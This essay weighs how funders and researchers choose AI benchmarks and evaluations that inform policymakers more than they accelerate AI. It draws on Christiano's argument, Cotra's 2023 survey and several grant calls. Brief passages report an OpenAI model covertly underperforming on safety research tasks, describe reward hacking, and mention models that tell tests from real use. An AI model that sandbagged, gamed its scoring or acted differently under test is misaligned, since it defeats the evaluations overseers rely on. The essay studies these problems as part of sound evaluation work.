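# Criteria for funding AI measurement that informs more than it accelerates

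## What an AI measurement is, who pays for it, and how it can speed AI up

AI measurement is testing what artificial intelligence systems can do. Governments want the results to help them decide which systems need rules, and forecasters want them as evidence of how fast the technology is advancing. Some AI companies have also tied promises to the results. In an "if-then commitment", a developer agrees to take a step, such as pausing training, if its system crosses a set capability threshold. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large grantmaker, argued in a 2025 request for proposals that such promises depend on accurate tests and that existing tests were not good enough.

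The same tests can also speed up the progress they measure. A result that shows a government how well AI does a job also shows developers where their systems fall short, and it may persuade investors that the job is worth automating. Funders and researchers have therefore proposed criteria for choosing projects that inform people more than they accelerate AI.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. LedgerTest, an invented example, has twenty tasks. In each task, the AI system gets one month's accounts of a made-up company, in which the test's makers have planted errors, and must find the correct closing balance. Its environment is a virtual computer with a spreadsheet program, a folder of invoices and bank statements, no internet connection and a two-hour limit. The scoring rule is a short program that awards 1 point if the balance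 is right to the penny and 0 otherwise. As a baseline for comparison, five working bookkeepers do the same tasks under the same conditions and get 16 right on average, or 80%. An AI model gets 9 right, so its score is 45%.

Many earlier tests had hardly any environment. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), they prompted a model the way a user would ask a chatbot a question. These tests miss most of what a model can do once it has tools and can work through a long job by itself.

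Some scoring rules are harder to write than others. A balance is right or wrong, but a reply to someone in distress can fail by doing harm or by withholding help that would have been safe to give. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for applicants to one of the AI company's grant programs, asks them to count both kinds of failure and to state exactly what counts as a pass.

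Twenty tasks is also rather few. If they are a random sample of bookkeeping problems, the standard error of the score is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 20), or about 11 percentage points, so a rival model that scores 55% may be no better. With 1,000 tasks the standard error falls to about 1.6 points. *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, Anthropic's 2024 funding call, favors tests with 1,000 or 10,000 tasks over tests with 100, and the smaller error is one good reason to do so.

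### Evaluations

An evaluation is the whole process of measuring a system: the tasks, the tools the model gets, the effort put into prompting it, the scoring and the reporting. Beth Barnes, who founded the nonprofit evaluator METR, told Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that a benchmark is "usually just a data set", whereas her group thinks in terms of a protocol. The evaluators first run the model on practice tasks and remove failures unrelated to its ability. Then they run the real test and watch for signs that the measurement has gone wrong.

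This could change the LedgerTest result a good deal. Suppose the evaluators notice on some practice tasks that the model's software cannot open scanned invoices. They fix it and run the twenty tasks again, and the model now gets 11 right, or 55%. Next they allow five attempts at each task and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. The score rises to 15, or 75%, though neither the benchmark nor the model has changed. A reader who sees only the 75% next to the bookkeepers' 80% will conclude that the model is nearly level with the bookkeepers, although they had only one attempt at each task.

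Leading models scored under 2% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, when it was released. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had scored 25%. Coefficient Giving pointed out that o3 used much more computing power while answering, and that OpenAI ran the test itself and had access to the benchmark. Much of the jump may still have come from a better model, but the two percentages alone don't show how much. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and considers the science of evaluation too young to certify a system as safe.

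A benchmark saturates when leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. LedgerTest would saturate once every major model got 19 or 20 right. Saturation can happen quickly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions for people with doctorates, the best AI score that Coefficient Giving cited from before o3 was 56%. Then o3 scored 87.7%, compared with 69.7% for the human experts. Barnes attributes part of the problem to people building tests from questions that are quick to label or easy to collect from the internet, which models tend to manage before they manage the real work.

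A score can also go up because a model has seen the answers. If LedgerTest's folders are on the internet, they may end up in the training data for a company's next model. The usual defense is a held-out test, whose items the makers keep from the public and from developers so that nobody can train a model on them. Coefficient Giving wants benchmark makers to keep a representative set of tasks private and measure the gap between public and private scores. A model that solves 90% of the public tasks and 40% of equally hard private ones has probably memorized some of the public answers.

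### Who pays

Philanthropies, governments and AI companies all fund this work. Open Philanthropy gave $25 million in grants through a 2023 call for benchmarks, and its 2025 call, which was open until April 1, offered between $200,000 and $5 million per grant. British and American government institutes used two benchmarks from the first round, LAB-Bench for biology and Cybench for computer security, when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, later issued a *Request for Proposals* on AI governance more broadly, which closed in January 2026. In it, the funder said it expected its giving to keep growing but was moving staff time away from the call and towards looking for gaps itself.

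Governments now spend substantial sums on AI measurement. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October for the AI Security Institute's testing and research. The institute has also paid outside researchers through its *AISI Challenge Fund*, which offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project and included evaluations among its subjects. In the United States, the standards agency NIST announced a platform in July 2026 that will grade models in selected areas with "exclusive data", as Kelley reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

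AI companies pay for tests of their own products. In 2024, Anthropic sought tests of abilities such as hacking, weapons development and AI research. Its newer $5 million program funds tests of how chatbots affect users' wellbeing, which measure behavior more than capability. Grantees work independently and publish open-source evaluations that any developer can use. In *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis*, Vota (2026) reports that a typical grant is $500,000 to $1.5 million and that Anthropic will not veto or delay findings.

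People disagree about whether terms like these make an evaluator independent. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about those evaluators' independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rest "entirely" on tests that companies produce or buy from vendors of their choice. That claim overlooks the government institutes, though they had to get access to unreleased models from the companies. The memo proposes a federal clearinghouse that would collect fees from the industry and assign the auditors.

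In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) also criticizes the philanthropies. He traces how billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, how those charities set up evaluation groups, and how staff move among the companies, charities and groups. He gives no instance of these ties changing a result, but they are relevant to his question, which is whether the public can trust the arrangement. They also matter for acceleration, because someone with a stake in an AI company may be lenient in judging whether a test will speed AI up.

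### How a test becomes training material

Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text and then improve it using rewards. They give it a task and let it try, say, sixteen times, and a program scores every attempt, so nobody has to mark the work by hand. If the task is a LedgerTest folder and four of the sixteen balances are right, the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the steps in those four attempts more likely and the steps in the other twelve less likely. Over thousands of tasks, the model gets better at them and often at similar tasks.

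A training environment is a task with an automatic score that developers can use to train a model. LedgerTest already qualifies, as do many good benchmarks, because the properties that make a test cheap and precise also make it suitable for training. In its 2024 call, Anthropic asked for automation wherever possible and for large numbers of tasks, both for sound scientific reasons.

Keeping the test items secret gives only partial protection here. A developer who reads a description of LedgerTest can write a program that invents 10,000 other companies, plants errors in their accounts and checks the balances. A model can then practice bookkeeping extensively on these accounts, and its score on the twenty secret folders will still be accurate.

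Even without training by reward, developers can raise a score by hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a system to improve its result on a particular test. A team might run LedgerTest every Friday, try a new prompt or a different mix of training text, and keep whatever raises the score. Some of these changes will make the model better at accounts in general, while others will only suit the quirks of the test's twenty folders.

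### Two routes to faster AI

The first way measurement can speed AI up is by guiding developers. A benchmark gives them a clear target, a way to tell which of their ideas work, and sometimes training material. Filan mentioned ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, as a case where making a benchmark "put a field on a track". Coefficient Giving had the same worry about more dangerous abilities, and in its 2025 call, it invited work on how to avoid turning them into "optimization targets".

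The second route is more interest and investment. If a model's score on LedgerTest rises from 45% to 85%, passing the bookkeepers' score, an investor can understand the news without knowing how the model works. Accounting firms may start to buy, and the money pays for more computing power and engineers. This can happen even if no developer trains on the test, and keeping the tasks secret doesn't prevent it if the scores are public. A test that gets no publicity can still guide the few developers who have it.

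A measurement's acceleration harm is the damage we should expect because it brings more capable AI sooner than it would otherwise have come. A public test adds little to this harm if developers already have something as good in-house. In an interview, Barnes said she had not seen much evidence that they did, but that it might be true. Developers have had time since then to build more in-house tests. The safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that publishing what AI systems can do reduces risk on balance, even if it attracts some investment.

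Many people don't think speeding up AI is harmful. The British package that funds more testing also puts an additional £60 million into a fund that invests in the country's AI companies, and HM Treasury presents AI-enabled growth as something everyone should share in. Someone who thinks faster AI is simply good might prefer the tests that motivate developers most. Criteria that limit acceleration matter only to people who think it is at least partly harmful, including those who would welcome faster progress in medicine but dread it in cyberattacks. For that last group, how much harm a test does depends heavily on which ability it measures.

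A measurement can have up to three kinds of benefit to weigh against its cost. Forecasting value is how much a result would improve people's predictions about AI. Decision value is how much a result would improve actual decisions, and it is zero if no decision would change. A LedgerTest score might shift economists' estimates of when AI will do most bookkeeping without changing any ministry's plans. Steering value is the good or harm a measurement does by changing what researchers and companies work on. If developers work to raise their chatbots' scores on a sound test of how chatbots treat people in crisis, those people may well be better off.

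## The argument that measurement can inform more than it accelerates

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (July 2023), Paul Christiano argued for publishing the results of capability evaluations. His nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, then housed the evaluation group that later became METR, and the group's staff had asked him to explain his view publicly. He wanted evaluators to release their tasks, their results and frank descriptions of where AI systems do well and badly. He even favored releasing small improvements in how the systems work when evaluators could not easily separate these from the results. He knew that many people who worry about AI disagreed with him.

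Much of his argument concerns language model agents. A language model by itself only produces text. In an agent, ordinary software turns the text into actions. The model writes a plan, the software carries out a step, such as running a program, and the model uses the result to choose the next step. AutoGPT, a program many people tried in 2023, worked like this, though not yet very well.

### Why publishing results might reduce risk

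Christiano claims that people handle AI better when they know what it can do. A company that underestimates the harm a thief could do with its model will guard it badly. Even a careful company can be misled by its tests if it wrongly assumes that its model can't tell a test from real use. He thinks governments respond mainly to dangerous abilities, and that they will have to learn about those abilities from measurements unless there is a dramatic accident. He guessed that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent", but he had no way to measure the gains.

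He also thought that outsiders would learn more from published results than developers would. A clear result is worth more to a minister, who lacks the feel for language models' strengths and weaknesses that people get from working with them every day. The keenest developers were already pushing so hard that shortages of chips and trained scientists would limit the effect of any extra enthusiasm.

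Any one publication probably has a limited effect on the pace of AI progress, which depends on researchers, hardware, investors, paying customers and good ideas. These cannot each account for most of it. Christiano thought that if people's worst fears about new products and bursts of media attention were all correct, the causes they named would together explain "way more than 100%" of the variation in the pace. His example was chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Several people discovered it independently within two months of the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, so keeping one discovery secret would have achieved little.

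His own evaluators' experiments with GPT-4 may be a test case. OpenAI described them in the document it published alongside the model, and one commentator suggested that AutoGPT's makers got the idea from reading it. If so, an evaluation sped up work on agents. But other programmers were already building similar tools, and the commentator put the effect at a few weeks at most.

### Trading a day now for part of a day later

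Christiano then argued that faster AI progress today is partly offset by slower progress later, because making easy improvements now leaves fewer for the richer industry that comes afterwards.

Suppose AI systems will become dangerous in 900 days, and people will then have 100 more days to prepare before it is too late. A publication speeds up work on agents by one day, shortening the first period to 899 days. Some easy improvements have then already been made, so progress in the second period is slower and it lasts 100.5 days. People lose half a day overall but gain half a day in the dangerous period. Christiano guessed that a later day is worth about twice as much as a day now, since researchers could study failures in systems close to the ones they fear, and governments would be paying more attention. On that guess, the publication has no net effect, because the weighted total is 1,100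 days with it (899 + 2 × 100.5) or without it (900 + 2 × 100).

More generally, if *g* is the fraction of a day given back and *v* is the value of a later day, the net effect, counted in present days, is *gv* − 1, which is positive only if *v* is greater than 1/*g*. Christiano guessed 0.5 for *g* and 2 for *v*, but he was sympathetic to values of *g* from 0 to 0.9 and thought *v* could often be much higher than 2.

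| Part of the day given back | Later day worth 1 day now | Later day worth 2 days now | Later day worth 4 days now |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −1.25 | −1.5 | −2 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

If none of the lost day is regained, the trade loses a full day, however valuable later days are. If 0.9 of a day is regained, the trade is a net gain once a later day is worth about 11% more than a day now. Someone who thinks every value from 0 to 0.9 is equally likely should expect to regain 0.45 of a day, so if later days count double, the trade loses a tenth of a day. "Roughly break-even" therefore fairly describes Christiano's guesses, but a modest change to either guess turns the loss into a gain.

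Payback could also be negative, as in the top row of the table. Christiano noted in a footnote that the average payback across all kinds of progress must be zero, because speeding everything up by a day brings the end forward by a day. Positive payback is therefore special to neglected areas, where later money would have done the work anyway. He thought that payback was probably positive for software and well below zero for improvements in the supply and quality of chips. The effect of a test that attracts investors therefore depends on what their money buys. If it buys existing chips, there may be less room to expand next year, but if it pays for new chip factories, later progress speeds up too.

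Christiano thought the previous ten years of AI were evidence against the view, held by some people, that momentum dominates everywhere, so that a day gained now brings further gains. By 2023 he nevertheless considered acceleration harmful on balance, though much less harmful than others feared.

Finally, he estimated that the benefits of sharing information are 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration, even without the special argument about agents, and called this "a wild guess". Even at the low end of that range, the benefits could be a fifth as large as he estimated and still equal the harm. But his estimate is for sharing information in general, and a funder has to decide about one test at a time. A test with a tenth of the usual benefit and all of the usual harm would have benefits only 0.5 to 1 times as large as the harm.

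### What has happened to agents since

Christiano was also relaxed about agents because he thought they were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. People can read the steps an agent takes, and a well-designed agent can do a given job with a weaker model inside it. Since nobody had to turn the agent's goal into a number, he also expected agents to become about as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring rule instead of doing the task.

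In 2023 people mostly built agents by wrapping software around a finished model. Developers now also use rewards to train models on long, automatically scored tasks, as in the bookkeeping example. This brings back the numerical goals that Christiano was glad to do without. There is also still reason to be suspicious of agents whose steps people can read. In late 2026 Zach Stein-Perlman passed on a finding by Marcus Williams that Astra, an OpenAI model, "covertly underperforms on safety research tasks". The finding covers only one model and one kind of task, but reading an agent's steps was supposed to expose this sort of behavior.

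The later slowdown that offsets some of the initial acceleration has probably shrunk as well. Christiano's estimate of half a day applied to a world that spent billions of dollars on bigger models and perhaps only millions on agents. Agents are now a major commercial product, so by his reasoning there is less neglected work for a publication to bring forward. AI may also have begun to speed up its own development. Thomas Kwa, who has worked at METR, cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had earlier. More code need not mean more progress, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI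 helping with the research.

Christiano had foreseen this and thought it did not change the calculation. If AI does much of the later research, a later day is harder to recover but also worth more, because AI can do safety work then too. That holds only if people use the AI for safety work. A funder who uses his method today should probably start by assuming that well under half a day is recovered, and would then need to believe that later days are worth at least four times as much.

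### Whether anyone acts on what tests find

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, doubted that knowing more would help much. He was answering a survey by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, who published the replies in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023). Soares thought there was a good chance that tests would fail to measure what mattered and give people a false sense of security. If tests did reveal a danger, he saw no workable plan for what to do next. He expected developers either to carry on, perhaps training their models until the warning signs disappeared, or to realize they were in deep trouble and switch to some quite different technology. He wanted hard limits on AI right away. He agreed that tests could help enforce such limits, but he didn't expect people to use them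 for that.

The worry about false security has a sound technical basis. Completing a task proves that a model can do it, but a model that fails might succeed with different tools or more effort. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on what a system can do or reliably forecast what future systems will do. The benefits Christiano describes should therefore come mostly from published results showing what models can do, and much less from published failures.

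Charts of scores over time can also mislead because, as *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) points out, most scores have no natural unit. A rise from 40% to 50% on a mixed set of tasks may be much more or much less progress than a rise from 80% to 90%, so a minister who judges the speed of AI progress by the slope of the line may be wrong.

Soares's complaint about the missing plan was still relevant three years later. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted a warning that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment is the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. But many useful decisions don't require a complete plan. For example, a company that learns its model is good at hacking can guard it better and restrict who can use it.

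Other skeptics say that even a frightening score will not make anyone with power act. *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (Charlie Guthmann, 2026) counted knowing when to sound the alarm among the benefits of benchmarks. Michael Dickens replied that safety researchers raise concerns about a new result and "the people with the actual power continue to ignore them". He said that Anthropic and OpenAI had released their latest models even though they had found that the models might cross thresholds for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Nick Laing thought that only an obvious jump in ability or a frightening incident would rouse the public, and that benchmarks were probably doing net harm by giving companies targets and attracting investors.

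Dickens's example is weaker than it looks, because the companies' own policies call for stronger safeguards when a model crosses such a threshold, but not necessarily for withholding it. But he and Laing are right that governments have not simply followed the evidence. AI systems improved enormously between 2023 and 2025, yet Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, found that the G7 countries' summer 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety".

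Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, had made a similar complaint in 2025 about EnigmaEval, a new set of long puzzles. AI systems scored under 10% on the easier problems and zero on the hard ones. Elmore said no scientific result would do the advocates' work for them. Jim Babcock answered that experts need to know where things stand as well.

News of new AI abilities also seems to influence people. Axios reported that the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with large gains in science, coding and computer security, had set off a debate inside OpenAI about how fast the AI race could safely go. But the people in that debate are developers, the group that Christiano expected to learn least from published results. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) provides a better example of how outsiders respond. The charity's fund for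 global catastrophic risks gave more than $1 million to projects on the risks of advanced AI, and cited the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to break into computer networks by itself. Both cases fit Laing's view that people respond to an obvious jump in ability, but they don't show that a benchmark score would have had the same effect.

### Who gets the benefit

Charlie Steiner, a safety researcher, asked online for someone to explain how capability benchmarks count as safety work, especially tests of how well AI does machine learning research. He wondered whether the scores were meant for legislators, or for police deciding when to raid a data center. He could easily see how they would help a developer building an AI to do machine learning research, who would learn where it needed to improve. Tests of whether AI can help make bioweapons didn't puzzle him in the same way, because there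 a company's wish to sell a decent product matches the public interest.

Some people who replied said that rules restricting AI need thresholds, and that many policymakers would want to regulate much more if they thought AI would matter. Others said that developers have plenty of their own tests, so a public one mostly informs everyone else, and that a benchmark covering a small part of a field is poor training material. One person guessed that the real audience was people in the technology industry who still think AI is a fad, but admitted that a test good enough to convince doubters may also convince them to invest, which is a problem for Christiano's claim about outsiders.

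Another participant suggested asking politicians and their staff what result would change their minds. The difficulty, as somebody replied, is that people are bad at predicting this about themselves, but even a poor answer would be more than many benchmark makers have. For example, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) explains the group's tests by what we could learn from them about AI's economic impact and the sources of its abilities. Those are good questions, but Steiner couldn't learn from them who would act differently after reading the score.

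Connor Leahy, then head of the AI safety company Conjecture, made a harsher charge in a January 2025 interview, The Trajectory's *Slamming the Brakes on the AGI Arms Race*. According to one of the people answering Steiner, Leahy said that AI companies use evaluators to confuse the public about a danger, much as cigarette companies used cancer researchers. If Leahy is right, Christiano was wrong about who gains most. Another participant disliked the comparison because the evidence that smoking causes cancer was far stronger than anything yet known about the risks of AI.

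Gabriel Alfour, who founded Conjecture with Leahy, gave a fuller version of the argument in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* (2026). He says that evaluators depend on companies for access to unreleased models, and that people inside the evaluation groups have told him they would lose that access if they voiced public criticism. He also thinks that evaluators shift the burden of proof. In his view, companies should have to show that their work will not kill everyone, but outside testing suggests that they may continue until someone else proves a danger. When he wrote, he knew of no outside evaluation that had caused a company to block, delay or restrict a model.

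Alfour wrote that testing makes sense only alongside laws that did not exist. His critics pointed out that some do exist. The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI requires outside evaluation of the most serious risks, and California and New York have passed laws of their own. They added that legislators can hardly require a test that nobody has invented yet. Alfour also accuses evaluators of keeping quiet about extinction, but not all of them do. Geoffrey Irving, whom Alfour lists as the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed that governments should slow the race to superintelligence now.

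METR's recent work offers support to both sides. Its staff had close access to Anthropic from August to October 2026, and METR said publicly that a risk report the company issued in August had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. An evaluator beholden to Anthropic would have been unlikely to do that. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That may well be a good reason, but the redaction also meant that the company decided how much the public would learn.

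### The unilateralist's curse

Funders have their own reasons to like tests. *What's the deal with evals* speculates that a finished test gives a funder something concrete to point to, and that AI companies like tests too. A grantmaker who knows she is biased toward tests might not want to rely on her own judgment, though she would have reason to consult other people even without that bias.

Suppose that any of five funders could pay for a benchmark that would do moderate harm, with a true value of −1, and that nobody could withdraw it once it was public. Each funder estimates the value honestly, with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and pays if the estimate is above zero. Each has about a 16% chance of paying by mistake. If *N* funders each have a chance *p* of making this mistake, the chance that at least one of them pays is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which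 is 50% for four funders, 58% for five and 82% for ten.

This is the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Everyone in the example means well and nobody's estimates are biased towards optimism, but the most optimistic funder decides for all. Bostrom and his colleagues consider several remedies, including a majority vote. If the five funders vote and abide by the result, the harmful benchmark goes ahead only when at least three of them are wrong, and the chance of that is about 3%. This works only if the funders' errors are at least partly independent, so voting won't help if all five rely on the same mistaken argument.

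The curse can also block good projects. If the benchmark's true value is +1 and any of the five can veto it, there is a 58% chance that at least one will. *Issues with centralised grantmaking* includes the related argument that concentrating money with a few funders may prevent some bad grants but will also leave good projects unfunded, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

### Cotra's survey

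In September 2023 Cotra was preparing two calls for proposals, one for benchmarks of agents and one for other studies of what language models could do in the real world. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner, but she thought the benefits would outweigh that harm. The work could convince people that such AI might come soon, if that was true, and make it possible to tie precautions to measured abilities. To find out whether most informed people would want to stop her, she wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. She tried to include people from universities, AI companies, policy groups and Soares's institute.

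Thirty of them answered. At first instinct, 16 liked the idea and 11 were torn. When asked for their considered view of whether the calls would do good or harm, ignoring what else the money and time could achieve, 11 said "Positive", 14 said "Lean positive", and one leaned negative. Nobody chose "Negative", and four, including Soares, had no idea. Respondents who agreed to be named included Christiano himself and Nick Bostrom, one of the philosophers who had described the curse.

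Even if all 17 people who didn't answer had been opposed, a majority of 25 out of 47 would still have been in favor. If Cotra had instead given each respondent a veto, one person leaning against the calls would have been enough to stop them.

One reader objected that somebody independent should have run the survey. Cotra was a senior official at a very large funder of AI safety work, her email began by saying that she wanted to launch the program, and the replies were not anonymous. A researcher who hoped for a grant might have hesitated to tell her the program was harmful. Her employer, Open Philanthropy, understood this problem in other settings, and its *Managing funder grantee dynamics responsibly* recommends regular surveys of grantees that allow or even require anonymity. Cotra did disclose that she was married to Christiano, so she barred ARC Evals from applying.

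For a majority of the 30 to have opposed the calls, 15 people would have had to hide their opposition, which seems unlikely. But some of the 14 who leaned positive may have been less sure than they said, so the lack of a majority against her is stronger evidence than the 25-to-1 split.

The choice of people matters more. All of them already worked on AI risk, and Cotra sent them the same one-page summary of the arguments. Twenty-five rated their views as largely independent, but people who read each other's work and talk to each other can share an error without noticing. Bostrom and his colleagues mention an argument for giving a vote to everyone an action affects. For AI, that would be nearly everybody, including many people who would be glad to have it sooner.

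The few written answers Cotra had permission to publish suggest that approval depended on the details. Jonathan Uesato was more confident about tests of dangerous abilities than about tests of general usefulness, because the former focus more on safety and do less to advance AI overall. Oliver Habryka, who leaned positive, thought it would be bad to spend $5 million on training advanced models in a wide range of game environments, but probably good to fund training runs costing less than about $1 million. Daniel Kokotajlo was as confident in the program as he ever was about AI strategy, but still thought there was a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time.

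## What grantmakers and researchers have asked of a proposed test

Cotra went ahead, and in November 2023 Open Philanthropy opened a call for benchmarks of language model agents, with grants of $300,000 to $3 million. It hoped that a high score would make skeptics much more open to the idea that AI might soon automate large parts of important professions, and that a low score would reassure people who feared a near-term catastrophe. Open Philanthropy thought almost no existing benchmark could do this. Most asked chatbots self-contained questions, and the few that tested agents mostly used games or small web tasks.

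### The "three Cs" of 2023

Open Philanthropy gave priority to construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale.

Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a score reflects the real-world property the test is meant to measure. If a psychologist measures well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, some unhappy people will say they are satisfied because it sounds better, and their scores will be too high. Open Philanthropy cared about how much agents would affect the world in the near future, so it preferred tasks that come up in real professions, with as few artificial elements as possible. Applicants could propose a game, but they had to argue for it well, because nobody knows how much real-world impact to infer from a given level of skill at chess.

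Consequential tasks are ones that would matter a great deal if an AI could do them. Open Philanthropy's example came from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had proposed telling an AI to make a million dollars. The funder would accept less ambitious tasks, but it generally wanted at least one that would take a typical expert in a common, well-paid profession a few hours or more.

On a continuous scale, scores rise gradually as models improve. Several benchmarks had recently jumped from under 10% to over 50%, and Open Philanthropy said it wasn't sure how to prevent such jumps. It suggested giving partial credit, using tasks of every difficulty from simple to very hard, and counting how often a person had to help. It also favored measuring quantities with no obvious maximum, such as how much an agent improves a piece of software.

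Open Philanthropy would also have liked benchmarks to be cheap to run, objective to score, exactly reproducible and large, but it expected these properties to conflict with the three Cs and let applicants sacrifice them. One task could take hours and cost thousands of dollars, people could judge the results, and ten or twenty tasks might be enough.

### The narrower call of 2025

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, set five requirements for new benchmarks in 2025. The benchmarks had to be relevant to a global catastrophe, test agents, have construct validity, be very difficult and follow good scientific practice. Applicants had to start from a plausible account of how a catastrophe could happen and test an ability that the catastrophe would depend on. The funder named four such abilities: doing AI research, quickly mastering unfamiliar competitive environments, undermining human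 oversight, and hacking.

Coefficient Giving preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities to tests of the general skills behind them. By this standard, a hacking test is better than a programming test, and a test of the hardest steps in hacking is better still. It applied the standard to Cybench, which it had funded. Cybench measures a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability, but doesn't directly test whether a model can find the most valuable "zero-day" flaws, meaning flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about.

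The funder had also raised its difficulty requirement. In 2023, tasks that took a typical expert a few hours were enough, but now it expected to need tasks that challenge the world's best experts and take them days or more. Short subtasks could help tell weak models apart, but a high score should require a model to work out which subtasks a job needs and combine them without supervision.

For Coefficient Giving, good scientific practice meant keeping some tasks private and documenting the model, the prompts and any software built around the model. It also listed four bonuses: compatibility with widely used testing software, fine-grained grading, chances for the model to get feedback and try again, and human scores for comparison.

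### Anthropic's ten principles and Ngo's four

Anthropic's 2024 call listed ten principles, including the preferences for automation and large numbers of tasks described earlier. Anthropic wanted tests that were as hard as expert work or relevant to the danger levels in its safety policy, with questions that models had not seen in training. Subject experts should write or review the material, and their scores on the test are often a useful comparison. Anthropic also asked for formats other than multiple choice and thorough documentation. It advised applicants to begin with one to five tasks, run a model on them and read what it did, since this often reveals that a test is too easy or measures the wrong thing.

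The last and most demanding principle is that a high score on a safety test should convince experts that the model could cause a major incident. In Anthropic's experience, when a model scored highly, experts usually looked again and decided that the result was not enough to worry them.

Anthropic and Open Philanthropy disagree most about a test's size and cost. A company that tests every new model has good reason to want a cheap, automatic test with thousands of questions, while a funder trying to change experts' minds may get more from ten tasks that nobody can dismiss.

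Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, judges ideas for tests by four criteria and often sees proposals that fail all of them. The first is scientific rigor. Ngo thinks it will often be worthless to predict a model's economic or scientific impact from tests of the model alone, because the impact depends on how people use the model and what society is like at the time. He also wants tests to be as simple as possible, since every arbitrary choice gives the makers another chance to steer the result, perhaps without meaning to.

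This directly challenges what Open Philanthropy wanted to measure in 2023. Even a test that perfectly imitated an accountant's job would not show whether the law lets firms use AI for it or whether clients will trust the work. The objection applies less to the 2025 call, because evaluators can check in a laboratory whether a model finds an unknown flaw in a program, even if they can't say how much damage would follow.

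Ngo's second criterion is that a test should give a signal across scales. A test with a single pass mark is informative only around when models reach it, so he would rather measure improvements over several orders of magnitude. His third is that the ability being tested should be clearly worrying. Hacking and deception qualify, but he thought automated AI research worried only people who already believed AI might destroy humanity. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, put automated AI research at the top of its list.

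A test should motivate a useful response. Ngo thinks people who don't know what action their test should trigger would often do better to work that out first. He expects new models, demonstrations and minor accidents to motivate people more than test scores do.

### Calls from 2026

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, invited proposals on trustworthy AI until May 2026, with up to $1 million for smaller projects and $5 million or more for larger ones. It warned that benchmark proposals without a credible argument for the benchmark's validity were unlikely to succeed. Its research agenda for the call, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), covers three kinds of validity. A test should have construct validity, predict how a system behaves in actual use (predictive validity), and stay informative when developers "teach to the test".

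The British government had different aims when it offered £4.5 million in 2026 for benchmarks in health and advanced materials, through Innovate UK's *Funding competition Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets*. Applicants had to publish an open benchmark, build a larger accompanying dataset, and show benefits for "evaluation and training" of AI models. Innovate UK would also reject any project that didn't quantify its potential market. A funder worried about acceleration would count much of this against a proposal.

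The company Snorkel AI argued even more plainly for influencing developers. Its announcement of grants for open benchmarks, *Closing the Evaluation Gap in Agentic AI*, praises people whose tests "define the major new vectors of development in AI".

| Source | What to measure | Difficulty | Scoring and size | Effect on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | Consequential professional tasks | Hours for a typical expert | Gradual scale; human judges and ten tasks acceptable | Weighed before launch, not a criterion |
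| Anthropic, 2024 | Realistic threats, advanced science and other abilities | Expert level | Automatic if possible; ideally 1,000 tasks or more | Not a criterion |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | Agents' abilities that a catastrophe depends on | Days for the best experts | Some tasks private; fine-grained grading a bonus | Not a criterion |
| Richard Ngo | Clearly worrying abilities | Informative over a wide range | As simple as possible | Not a criterion |
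| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Properties relevant to safety | No set level | Must stay valid when developers train for it | Not a criterion |
| Innovate UK, 2026 | Health and materials science | No set level | Open benchmark plus a larger dataset | Usefulness for training is a merit |
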